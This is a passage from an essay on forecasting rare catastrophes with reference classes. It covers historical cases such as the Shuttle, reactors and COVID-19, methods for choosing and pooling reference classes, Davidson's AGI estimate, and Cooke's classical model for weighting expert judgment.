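*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) develops a more general version of this score. It can compare two forecasts after a single event, and researchers can multiply the results from successive events. If the superforecasters' probability was right, the ratio had a 2.3% chance of being 3.7 and would otherwise be 0.94, for an average of exactly 1. Because of this average, the chance that luck alone ever raises the product to 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even for related events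 if the forecasters update after each result. But the tournament's participants made all their AI forecasts in 2022, so multiplying their four ratios overstates the evidence.

The Shuttle gives the strongest evidence for using the long record. Two losses in 135 flights were about 1,000 times more probable at the record's failure rate of 8% per flight than at management's 1 in 100,000. But Feynman's lower rate for mature rockets, 1 in 50, implies about 4% per flight with two boosters, which made the result about 70 times more probable than 8% did. The best of the three forecasts therefore used the long record, adjusted by Feynman for improvements in rockets.

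For house prices, the ratio is between 2.8 and 8 in favour of the 14-country record, depending on whether the forecaster thought the United States was in a boom. For swine flu, it is almost 4 in favour of the 250-year record over the class of two new strains.

The reactor result depends on when the count stops. In 1975, when the record contained no accidents affecting the public, Laplace's rule gave a rate of about 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, ten times the WASH-1400 rate. If both rates are treated as exact, the three accidents by March 2011 favour the Laplace rate by 1.5 to 1. With no further accidents by the end of 2025, the evidence favours WASH-1400 by 10 to 1. But a rate based on zero accidents is very uncertain, and allowing for that makes the 2025 comparison roughly a tie. The operating record seriously challenged the engineers' estimate only after the accidents had happened.

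Other disputes can't be scored this way. Ioannidis presented 10,000 deaths as a scenario, and neither Sencer's warning about swine flu nor Rajan's about finance came with a number. Paulson calculated how far house prices would have to fall to return to their trend, not how likely they were to fall that far. Rajan and Paulson identified the danger and Ioannidis's figure was far too low, but that isn't enough to calculate how much more or less to trust each of them.

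### Four explanations of who was closer

Later changes make a historical record misleading only if they affect the quantity that forecasters take from it. Medicine and travel had changed enormously by the time of COVID-19, but the share of Americans infected in the 1957 pandemic was still a far better guide than the 1% that Ioannidis assumed. Better hospitals reduce the share of patients who die, but they do much less to stop a new virus from spreading. AI progress, however, sped up in 2024, so people who gave weight to the slower years before then made forecasts that were too low.

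Another explanation is that a record predicts well if it contains extremes comparable to the coming one. House prices fit this explanation, since the American data from 1972 onward contained no national fall, while the IMF's data contained 20 busts. Gerardi and colleagues' test on foreclosures in Massachusetts does not fit, because the longer record did worse even though only it included a fall in prices. The borrowers in that record were too different from those whose foreclosures were being predicted.

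Some records may never contain a comparable extreme. *Regression to the Tail* (2020) finds that the cost overruns of the Olympic Games have a fat tail, and argues that one will eventually exceed the worst so far. It says pandemics and wars tend to behave the same way. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that in part of the tail for IT projects, the fitted curve has no finite average. This is a problem for Kahneman and Tversky's correction, which moves an estimate towards the class average. If that average does not exist, the forecaster has nothing to move the estimate towards, and the average of the recorded projects will keep jumping as new disasters occur.

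Forecasters may also go wrong when growth compounds, because small differences in the growth rate become large differences in the result. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters put spending on the largest AI training run at $35 million, compared with Epoch AI's $60 million. They also expected much slower growth. After eight years, their figures imply spending of about $60–80 million, while Epoch AI's imply between $600 million and $11 billion, so a gap of less than a factor of two grows to at least a factor of seven.

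This explanation fits AI, where forecasters who assumed growth would continue usually came closer. It does not fit the March 2020 forecast of 100 million American COVID-19 cases within four weeks, which also assumed continued growth and was far too high. A forecaster can know that something multiplies without knowing when it will slow down.

The fourth explanation is that a mechanism-based model works when somebody has measured each of its links. The forecasts by Lehman's analysts fit this well. They were about right on how falling prices would lead to losses, which data from different cities could show. Their estimate of the chance of a national fall, which nobody had measured, was probably far too low. Rajan's warning is the exception, because he described the crisis better than most people who had data, though he had not measured the links in his argument, from managers' pay to banks'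 refusal to lend to each other.

With nine cases and four explanations, it is easy to find an explanation that seems to fit each result. I give most weight to the second and fourth, because a forecaster can check in advance whether a record includes a large fall and whether a step in a model rests on data. The other two depend on whether a process has changed enough to matter and when growth will stop, which are usually the questions the experts are already arguing about.

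### Larger tests of base rates

Studies with thousands of forecasts avoid the problem of having only a few famous cases. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock published the best-known one in 2016. Their team took part in four annual tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015, with questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or up to an hour of it, including advice to start from a comparison class (another name for a reference class). They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 12% better than the others' each year.

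Learning about comparison classes may not be why the forecasters improved. In the first year, some volunteers took a different course, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, compared with 10% for those who learned about comparison classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which methods they had used, and their forecasts were more accurate when they reported using comparison classes. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive", because people often misreport how they reached a judgment.

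They therefore looked at what forecasters had written. They trained a program on 200 explanations to recognise comparison classes, then applied it to nearly 97,000 explanations from two sets of tournaments. For a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is the kind of reasoning the program was trained to recognise.

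Forecasters who used comparison classes more often were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 online workers in 2019 and 0.32 in the earlier tournaments, so this accounts for about 3% and 10% of the differences in accuracy, respectively. These forecasters also wrote longer explanations and were more likely to weigh opposing arguments, which predicted accuracy about as well. Careful forecasters may simply do all three.

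This evidence covers ordinary political and economic questions much better than rare events. The 2019 questions stayed open for 97 days on average. Karvetski and colleagues also excluded 41% of that year's forecasts because the crowd already gave the correct answer a probability of about 95% or more. They did this to remove questions that were nearly over, but the rule would also remove most forecasts about unlikely events that did not happen.

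The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 1 in 10,000 scores 0.9998, where 1 is the worst possible score, even though the first forecaster's probability was 100 times higher. A person could therefore do very well in these tournaments and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the risks in the table.

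### What happened when governments required it

Construction provides a different kind of test, because Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 transport projects approved after that date with 50 projects from an earlier government study. The average overrun had fallen from 38% to 5%. Britain had aimed to finish half of its projects within budget and finished 62% within budget. The United States, which did not use the method, had aimed for 70% and achieved 53% across 68 projects.

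The earlier British study covered other kinds of public projects as well as transport, so the fall from 38% to 5% may not be entirely due to the method. Park also counted only finished projects, which leaves out any that the government cancelled because they became too expensive. The method corrected the average much better than it predicted individual projects, whose costs ranged from 58% below budget to 176% above it. For someone worried about rare disasters, that largest overrun matters more than the average.

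In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of the method and found mostly positive results, with some exceptions. Iceland's road authority had little to gain because its forecasts were already accurate. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement, apparently because the people producing the estimates still had political reasons to shape them. Among 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some good projects as well as some bad ones, with no overall economic gain.

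The choice of reference class matters here too. Flyvbjerg found that road projects overran their budgets by an average of 20%, while Chapman reported a typical overrun of 2.7% for Swedish road projects. A Swedish planner who added 20% to a road budget would probably have asked for too much money.

Cantarelli and colleagues also report that the method works well only when the past projects are similar enough to the new one, and that rare types, such as nuclear power plants, may never provide a large enough sample. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one study proposes using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Forecasters make the same kind of substitution for unprecedented catastrophes, and the method's good record with British roads is little evidence that the substitution works.

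### How hindsight selects the cases

The cases in the table are famous partly because someone was badly wrong, so they are a poor sample of all forecasts. If Challenger had flown safely and NASA had retired the Shuttles early, few people would remember management's figure. Cases in which people used a historical record to make sensible forecasts for decades do not become famous either.

Successful forecasters are selected in a similar way. Suppose 100 analysts each predict a different disaster, and each disaster has a 5% chance of happening. About five will be right, even if none knows more than the others. Journalists will then write about those five, and their reasoning will look convincing because readers know the predictions came true. Paulson and Rajan had good arguments, but to judge whether arguments like theirs are usually right, we would need a list of everyone who made a similar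 case about some market, including those who lost money.

A tournament reduces this problem because the organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap no larger than chance could produce. The olympiad question stands out because it was the most surprising of the four AI results. If perfectly calibrated forecasters gave 38 independent events a 2.3% chance each, there would be a 59% chance of at least one happening, and someone could cite it afterwards as proof of bad forecasting. The superforecasters' low forecasts for the other three AI results are better evidence that they misjudged AI.

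Even a fairly chosen event cannot refute a low probability. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so Lehman's analysts may have been unlucky. Someone who had thought their 5% figure ten times as likely to be right as the rival figure of 40% should still have slightly favored it after the crash, because the crash was only eight times as likely under the rival figure.

If 2100 arrives without an existential catastrophe from AI, people will be able to compare the two groups' forecasts, but that outcome is less informative than a catastrophe would be. It would favour the sceptics by a ratio of 99.88 / 80, or about 1.25 to 1. A person who now finds the two groups equally credible would then put the chance that the sceptics' figure was right at only 56%.

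## Mathematical methods for choosing and combining reference classes

Philosophers and statisticians have looked for rules that help a forecaster decide between reference classes before the outcome is known, because waiting for it is slow and, after a catastrophe, the answer would come too late to use. Some of these rules select a single class, while others combine several into one estimate.

### The narrowest class with enough data

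Reichenbach, who stated the reference class problem in 1949, proposed that forecasters use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 1986) illustrates the rule with baseball. A fan wants to know the chance that the New York Mets will win their next game, a home game with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. The fan knows how often the Mets win at home, both overall and when Gooden pitches, but has no figures for games with Hernandez. Under Reichenbach's rule, the fan would use home games with Gooden pitching. A class containing only the next game would be narrower, but it has no record.

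Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts the rule but adds that forecasters should narrow a class only by features correlated with the outcome. An American court, for example, had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled through John F. Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips, and it used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on a bridge, but there was no reason to think his job affected how much he carried. For Franklin, the ideal class contains the cases that share every relevant feature, as long as there are enough of them.

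Often too few past cases share all the relevant features. Carrying a crew and using solid-fuel rockets were both relevant to the risk of losing a Space Shuttle, but the only American launches with both features were the Shuttle's own 24 flights. Franklin quotes an extreme example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin describes estimating a Texan philosopher's chance of being a millionaire as an unsolved problem. If the two classes gave similar answers, it would hardly matter which one the forecaster used, but when they conflict this badly, any combination of them is unreliable.

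The philosopher Henry Kyburg developed more detailed rules from 1961 onwards, giving each class a range instead of a single figure. If one range lies inside the other, Kyburg treats the classes as agreeing, and the forecaster uses the tighter range. If neither range lies inside the other, they conflict, and the forecaster uses the range for the narrower class. For example, if the Mets win 40–80% of home games but 10–60% of home games with Gooden and Hernandez, the forecaster uses the second range because its class is narrower. If the ranges conflict and neither class contains the other, as with all home games and all games with Hernandez, the forecaster uses neither and looks for a third class.

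These rules give a strange answer for AI. None of the 800 technologies in Gildea's study wiped out humanity. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the risk from the next one is below 0.37%. If the forecaster keeps only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the same calculation gives a range of 0 to 63%. The first range lies inside the second, so under Kyburg's rules the two classes don't conflict and the forecaster should use the first. The class of dangerous technologies is set aside because it has so little data, even though it is the one that resembles AI in the way that worries people.

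### Similarity against sample size

A forecaster can do better with a less similar class if it is much larger. Suppose the true risk in a new case is 10%. A narrow class contains 20 past cases with the same true risk, and a broad class contains 2,000 cases with a true risk of 14%. The typical error from chance in an observed rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true risk and n is the number of cases. This comes to 6.7 percentage points for the narrow class and 0.8 for the broad one. The broad class is also wrong by 4 points on average, so its total error is typically √(4² + 0.8²), or about 4.1 points. That is still smaller than the narrow class's error. The narrow class would need about 54 cases to do as well.

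This calculation uses the true risks, which a forecaster does not know. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) proposes a way to make the trade-off from the data alone. A very narrow class is like a wiggly curve through every point on a graph. It fits past cases closely, but partly by copying their random variation, so it predicts new cases badly. A very broad class is like a straight line through points that clearly follow a curve. Statisticians have formulas for choosing between such curves, and Cheng argues that they can use the same formulas to choose between reference classes.

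The best known is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates the forecaster estimates, and L is the probability that those rates give to the record. A lower score is better, so an extra rate is justified only if it improves the fit enough to lower the score. Suppose a record contains 20 disasters in 200 cases, and some feature divides it into 50 cases with ten disasters and 150 cases with ten disasters. Treating them as one class scores 132.0 and splitting them scores 127.5, so the forecaster should split. With a tenth of the data and the same rates, one class scores 15.0 and two score 16.4, so the forecaster should keep the broad class.

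The method is not useful for events that have never happened. If no class contains an event, a rate of zero fits the record of every class perfectly, so L is 1 and the score is 2k. The method therefore always selects the broadest class, whatever its members are like.

Cheng claims only to have solved the problem for courts. In a lawsuit over cancer caused by a chemical spill, the plaintiff might compare herself with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, while the company compares her with smokers. The jury only has to decide which of the two classes is better, and nobody knows how to find the best class of all. Disputes between experts also often involve two sides and two classes, but they usually lack the data that the formula needs. Franklin considers Cheng's approach respectable, but points out that other statistical methods give similar answers and that statisticians still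 disagree about why any of them works.

### Testing a class on the past

A forecaster with plenty of data can also back-test a class by using it to make forecasts for past dates. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) back-tested classes using data on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm and year, they found earlier firms with similar values on some measure, using only results that a forecaster could have known at the time. They then checked where the firm's actual growth fell among the results of its class. With a good class, actual growth should fall in the bottom 10% of those results 10% of the time, and in the bottom 50% of them 50% of the time. Firms with similar past profit margins made an especially good class.

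In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, Theising (2024) condensed many measures of each firm into a few and matched firms on those, which improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon. Each class had to contain at least 20 firms. Only 48% of the observations in this large dataset still had a recorded result ten years later, so the ten-year forecasts mostly describe firms that lasted.

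Back-testing also helps when two good reference classes disagree. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that if two models give very different predictions for a large share of a population, the outcomes for that share will show that at least one model is wrong and how to improve it.

Höltgen shows that calibrated probabilities lead to good decisions when they are calibrated among events with similar stakes. Forecasters can back-test a catastrophe model on smaller disasters of the same kind, which are more common, but a model that does well on those may still lead to bad decisions about catastrophes. A pandemic model could be right about hundreds of outbreaks that each kill 10,000 people and wrong about the one that kills 100 million, and that error would matter more than all the successes.

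### Giving similar cases more weight

Instead of drawing a line around a class, a forecaster can include many cases and count the similar ones more heavily. If w is the weight of a case, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the estimate is

Σwy / Σw

Suppose three of the ten most similar cases ended in disaster, as did nine of 90 less similar ones. Giving each of the ten a weight of 1 and each of the 90 a weight of 0.1 produces (3 + 0.9) / (10 + 9), or 21%. The ten similar cases alone give 30%, and all 100 counted equally give 12%. The weighted estimate has about as much random error as one from 33 equally weighted cases.

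*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that a forecasting method based on similarity predicted film revenues better than regression, the standard statistical technique. A related method in *Assessing Box Office Performance* (2014) also beat regression on films. Film executives tend to use far fewer cases than these methods do. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of one major studio usually compared a new film with a single earlier one and had never used more than two.

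Lovallo and colleagues also studied private-equity investors and found that a whole class of comparable deals worked better than a few familiar ones. McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise in which one such group expected a return of about 50% on a current investment. After filling in a table of similar investments, the group saw that its estimate was more than double the return those investments had earned.

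When there are few past cases, experts can supply them from memory. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list as many similar situations as they could, rate how similar each one was, and say which outcome of the new situation it pointed to. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not adjust it to fit their first impression. The experts had to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time, and those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

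Theising and colleagues object that people choose such analogies subjectively and may list whichever cases come to mind most easily. This matters more for AI than for the eight conflicts. Someone worried about AI would rate the extinction of large mammals as very similar and the spread of electricity as less so, and a sceptic would do the opposite, so the forecasts the administrator calculated from their ratings would still differ.

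### Two averages of 0.12% and 20%

If several classes survive these tests, the forecaster has to combine them. Take the 0.12% and 20% that sceptical and concerned participants gave in 2023 for the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. A linear pool with equal weights gives

(0.12% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10.1%

To get the geometric mean of odds, the forecaster converts each probability to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root:

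√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%

With equal weight on the two figures, the geometric mean is a sixth of the linear pool. The gap grows to about tenfold if the lower figure gets 90% of the weight, because the linear pool then gives 2.1% and the geometric mean 0.2%.

The linear pool is right if one of the two classes is correct and the weights are the chances that each is the correct one. It also suits decisions about large losses. If there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 20%, the overall risk is at least 10%, however low the other figure is. Linear pooling also ensures that if two catastrophes cannot both happen, their pooled chances add up to the pooled chance of either happening, which is not generally true of geometric means.

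The case for the geometric mean is that evidence multiplies odds. Its supporters treat each forecaster as having judged the strength of much the same evidence, with some error. Averaging those judgments means averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is what the geometric mean does. It also gives the same result whether forecasters update on shared new evidence before or after averaging. A linear pool with fixed equal weights does not. If both sides see new evidence that makes catastrophe four times as likely relative to no catastrophe, the linear pool gives 25% when they update first and 31% when they pool first.

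The drawback of the geometric mean is that one very low figure can drag it down. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%, and a forecast of zero would make it zero. The 1975 reactor study made this kind of mistake when it took a geometric average of two failure rates, one of which its reviewers thought absurd.

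Multiplying the odds without taking a root gives a third answer. Loui describes a formula in Kyburg's system for combining two classes with chances x and y as if they were independent:

xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy)

Multiplying the odds gives 50% for the Texan philosopher. For 0.12% and 20%, it gives 0.03%, lower than either. The formula uses 50% as the starting point, so even the 20% counts as evidence against catastrophe. A forecaster who started from 1%, and thought the two sides had independent evidence, would divide the result by the starting odds and get 2.9%. Most forecasters of AI risk have read the same arguments, so their evidence is far from independent, and multiplying their odds would count it twice.

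### Updating the weights

If the reference classes are rival hypotheses, the forecaster should update the classes' weights as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed evidence under that class, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. This also removes the inconsistency in the linear pool. In the new-evidence example, a forecaster who updates the weights as well as the two forecasts gets 31% in either order.

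An uneventful period changes the weights very little. With a constant hazard rate, a 20% chance of catastrophe over the whole period leaves a √0.8, or 89.4%, chance of getting through the first half. A 0.12% chance leaves 99.94%. If the two classes start with equal weights, the weight on the 20% class after half the period is

0.894 / (0.894 + 0.9994) ≈ 47%

The pooled forecast for the remaining half is then 5%, down from 10% for the whole period, almost entirely because half as much time is left. At this rate, the weight on the 20% class would fall to 10% only after more than 750 years without a catastrophe.

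A constant rate also poorly describes what the concerned participants believed, since they expected most of the danger to come with AI that surpasses people. Years without disaster before such AI arrives are therefore even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, though decades of its wide use without disaster would be much stronger evidence.

Weights can change faster when the two sides disagree about something that happens more often than extinction. For example, the concerned group gave a 43% chance to economic growth of more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the sceptics gave it 2%. Such growth would raise the weight on the concerned group's view from 50% to 96%, and its absence would lower the weight to 37%. But this tests the groups' beliefs about growth, and the forecaster would still have to decide how much being right about growth should count when forecasting catastrophe.

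### Learning from several classes at once

Partial pooling is useful when the classes are related and each has its own record. Suppose three types of rocket have different numbers of flights behind them. Estimating each type separately leaves the newest with almost no data, and treating them all as one type ignores real differences. Partial pooling gives each type the estimate

(s + mμ) / (n + m)

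where s is the number of failures in n flights, μ is the average failure rate across types, and m is the number of imaginary flights that the average is worth. The more the types really differ, the smaller m should be. In this example, μ is 4% and m is 50, which corresponds to true failure rates that typically vary by about 2.7 percentage points around the average.

| Rocket | Failures | Own failure rate | Partially pooled estimate |
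|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 20 in 400 flights | 5% | 4.9% |
| Type B | 6 in 200 flights | 3% | 3.2% |
| Type C | 0 in 10 flights | 0% | 3.3% |

The estimate for type A hardly changes, because its 400 real flights outweigh the 50 imaginary ones. Type C's estimate comes mostly from the other types. Laplace's rule would have given type C an 8.3% chance of failure. That rule is the special case in which μ is one half and m is 2, so it assumes that a typical rocket fails on half its flights.

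This helps explain why tiny reference classes produce such high estimates of AI risk. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of extinction from the three past jumps in economic growth, mainly because the rule starts from a probability of one half. If the forecaster keeps m at 2 but sets μ to 0.12%, the figure from the 800 technologies, the same three jumps give 0.05%, which is about 400 times lower.

The lower figure is not necessarily better. Partial pooling assumes that the forecaster had no reason, before looking at the records, to think one class more dangerous than another. That is reasonable for three types of rocket, but it is much less reasonable to assume that machines smarter than people are about as dangerous as bicycles. The sceptics and the concerned group disagree about whether to make that second assumption.

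### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these methods produce a probability that holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in a million to the risk. The overall estimate is then about a thousand times the report's figure.

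To judge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues use the share of scientific papers that journals retract. The raw rate in biomedicine was about 6 in 100,000. One statistical model estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard the retraction rate as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish between mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. American physicists made a mistake in the model in 1954, when they expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and it yielded 15. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, although the theory they were using covered it.

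Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One study had put the risk that a collider would produce a form of matter capable of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step means a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Other researchers later found that the study had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. The corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody knew that until the collider had been running for five years.

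The formula matters most for very low estimates. The French company Areva put the chance of a meltdown in its new reactor at 1 in 1.6 million per year. If there is a 1% chance that Areva's model is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 5,000, as the world's operating record roughly suggests, then the overall risk is about 1 in 380,000, or four times Areva's figure. For AI, the sceptics' estimate rises from 0.12% to 2.1% if there is a 10% chance that their argument is wrong and the risk in that case is 20%. The same doubt about the concerned group's argument lowers its estimate only from 20% to 18%.

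Ord and colleagues argue that this need not make people afraid of everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but they say that not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This argument works for pencils because there is no plausible way for them to cause a disaster. It works less well for AI policy, where Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could themselves increase the risk. An argument that a restriction is safe may also be flawed.

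Independent arguments can reduce the problem. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three separate reasons why it would not create a dangerous black hole. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. Experts who share a theory or have read the same papers do not provide this protection.

The formula also needs its own reference class for how often arguments fail. Retraction rates describe biomedical papers, so a forecaster has to decide whether arguments about AI fail more often. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what it is for colliders. Even so, rough numbers are enough to show that a published risk of one in a billion deserves little trust at face value.

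### Davidson's estimate of when AGI will arrive

Davidson combined several of these methods in a 2021 estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule alone would have given 20%, mostly because it assumes too high a chance of success in the first year. Davidson used four reference classes to find a more believable first-year chance.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
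|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | More than 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Less than 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1/100, or less than 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

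The best data were for the least relevant class, the mathematical conjectures. Davidson found no precise formula useful for choosing a range, so he used his judgment to set it at 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. This choice affected the result more than any other step. If each calendar year counts as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.5% at the low end of the range and 8.9% at the high end.

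The next steps were more mathematical. Counting calendar years gave a central estimate of 4%, counting researchers' years of work gave 8%, and counting growth in the computing power used for AI gave 15%. Davidson put an initial weight of 30% on each and 10% on AGI being impossible. A simple linear pool of these figures gives

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 8.1%

The full calculation gave 7.5%, partly because Davidson also updated the weights to account for the absence of AGI since 1956. For example, a starting value of 1/100 implies a 61% chance of no AGI in 64 years, and a starting value of 1/1,000 implies 94%. If both began with a weight of 50%, the first's weight would fall to 39% by 2020 and the second's would rise to 61%.

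Events so far have provided little evidence about the result. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. These figures imply that Davidson's model gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025, compared with about 7% under Laplace's rule. AGI did not arrive, which favours Davidson's model over Laplace's rule by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 to 1.

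The more serious difficulty is that Davidson's method could only lower its forecast between 2021 and 2026, because the only new evidence it counted was more years without AGI. In the same years AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so the old rate of 1/170 a year for conjectures no longer described the field. Davidson had deliberately left out such evidence and offered the result as a prior for others to update. Someone who used the 4.6% as a finished forecast in 2026 would have ignored most of what had happened since 2021.

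### Reporting the range

Davidson published the range of 1% to 18% alongside the central estimate, with an online tool that let readers enter their own weights. This is better practice than giving one number. For AI catastrophe, the pooling rules turn the same two figures into anything from 0.03% to 10%, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from the rule. A forecaster should report each estimate, the reference class behind it, and the weights.

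Reporting a range has drawbacks. A range as wide as 0.12% to 20% is almost impossible to prove wrong, so a forecaster can use it to avoid accountability, and readers can quote whichever end suits them. A range also doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a safeguard is worth paying for only if the risk is above 5%. It is worth buying under the linear pool but not under the geometric mean, while the range leaves the decision to the government. The government must either buy the safeguard or not, and if it treats the two classes as rival hypotheses, buying makes sense only if it thinks the 20% class has at least a one in four chance of being right.

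## Procedures for settling disagreements between forecasters

Forecasters who can't agree on a formula for weighting reference classes may still agree on a procedure and accept its result. One option is to test the forecasters on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed this approach in the 1980s and called it the classical model. An analyst asks a panel of experts target questions, which nobody can answer from existing data, and seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true answer.

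The analyst then gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, depends on how plausible the expert's hits and misses would be if their probabilities were right. With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges miss three or more answers about 7% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time, so an expert who misses five is almost certainly overconfident. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, so experts cannot do well just by giving very wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and combines the others' distributions in a linear pool, using the products as weights.

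Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies that used the model, with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. To see whether luck explained the differences between experts, they randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

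Researchers can rarely check the answers to the target questions, so they set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found the same in 26 of 33 studies from an earlier version of the collection. The performance-weighted forecasts did better because they were more informative, although their accuracy scores were slightly lower.

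Earlier tests had mixed results. Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weighting had an advantage in nine of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Colson and Cooke consider this test unfair because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the panel is then scored on that same question.

Much of the model's benefit comes simply from asking experts for ranges. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella, and the true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but combining their full distributions gave a middle estimate close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging the middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65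 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the errors by a factor of only 1.13 (1.65/1.46) compared with equal weights.

The main objection is that seed questions may not resemble the target. Cooke and colleagues accept that if something peculiar to the seed questions caused the differences between experts, the results "might not extend to the variables of interest". An analyst studying AI catastrophe could use benchmark scores as seed questions, but an expert who predicts those well may be no better than others at judging whether AI will kill people. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of catastrophic risk, so weighting by accuracy would probably have changed the combined estimate very little. Ten seed questions are also too few to test whether someone can tell a 1% risk from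 a 0.01% risk.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the weights after leaving out three questions at a time. Seven of the experts could each get all of the weight or none, depending on which three questions they left out.

### Reciprocal scoring

If no suitable seed questions exist, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong records and split them into two teams that have no contact. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the closest predictions earn the largest prizes. The organisers can pay out within days, even if the question is about 2100.

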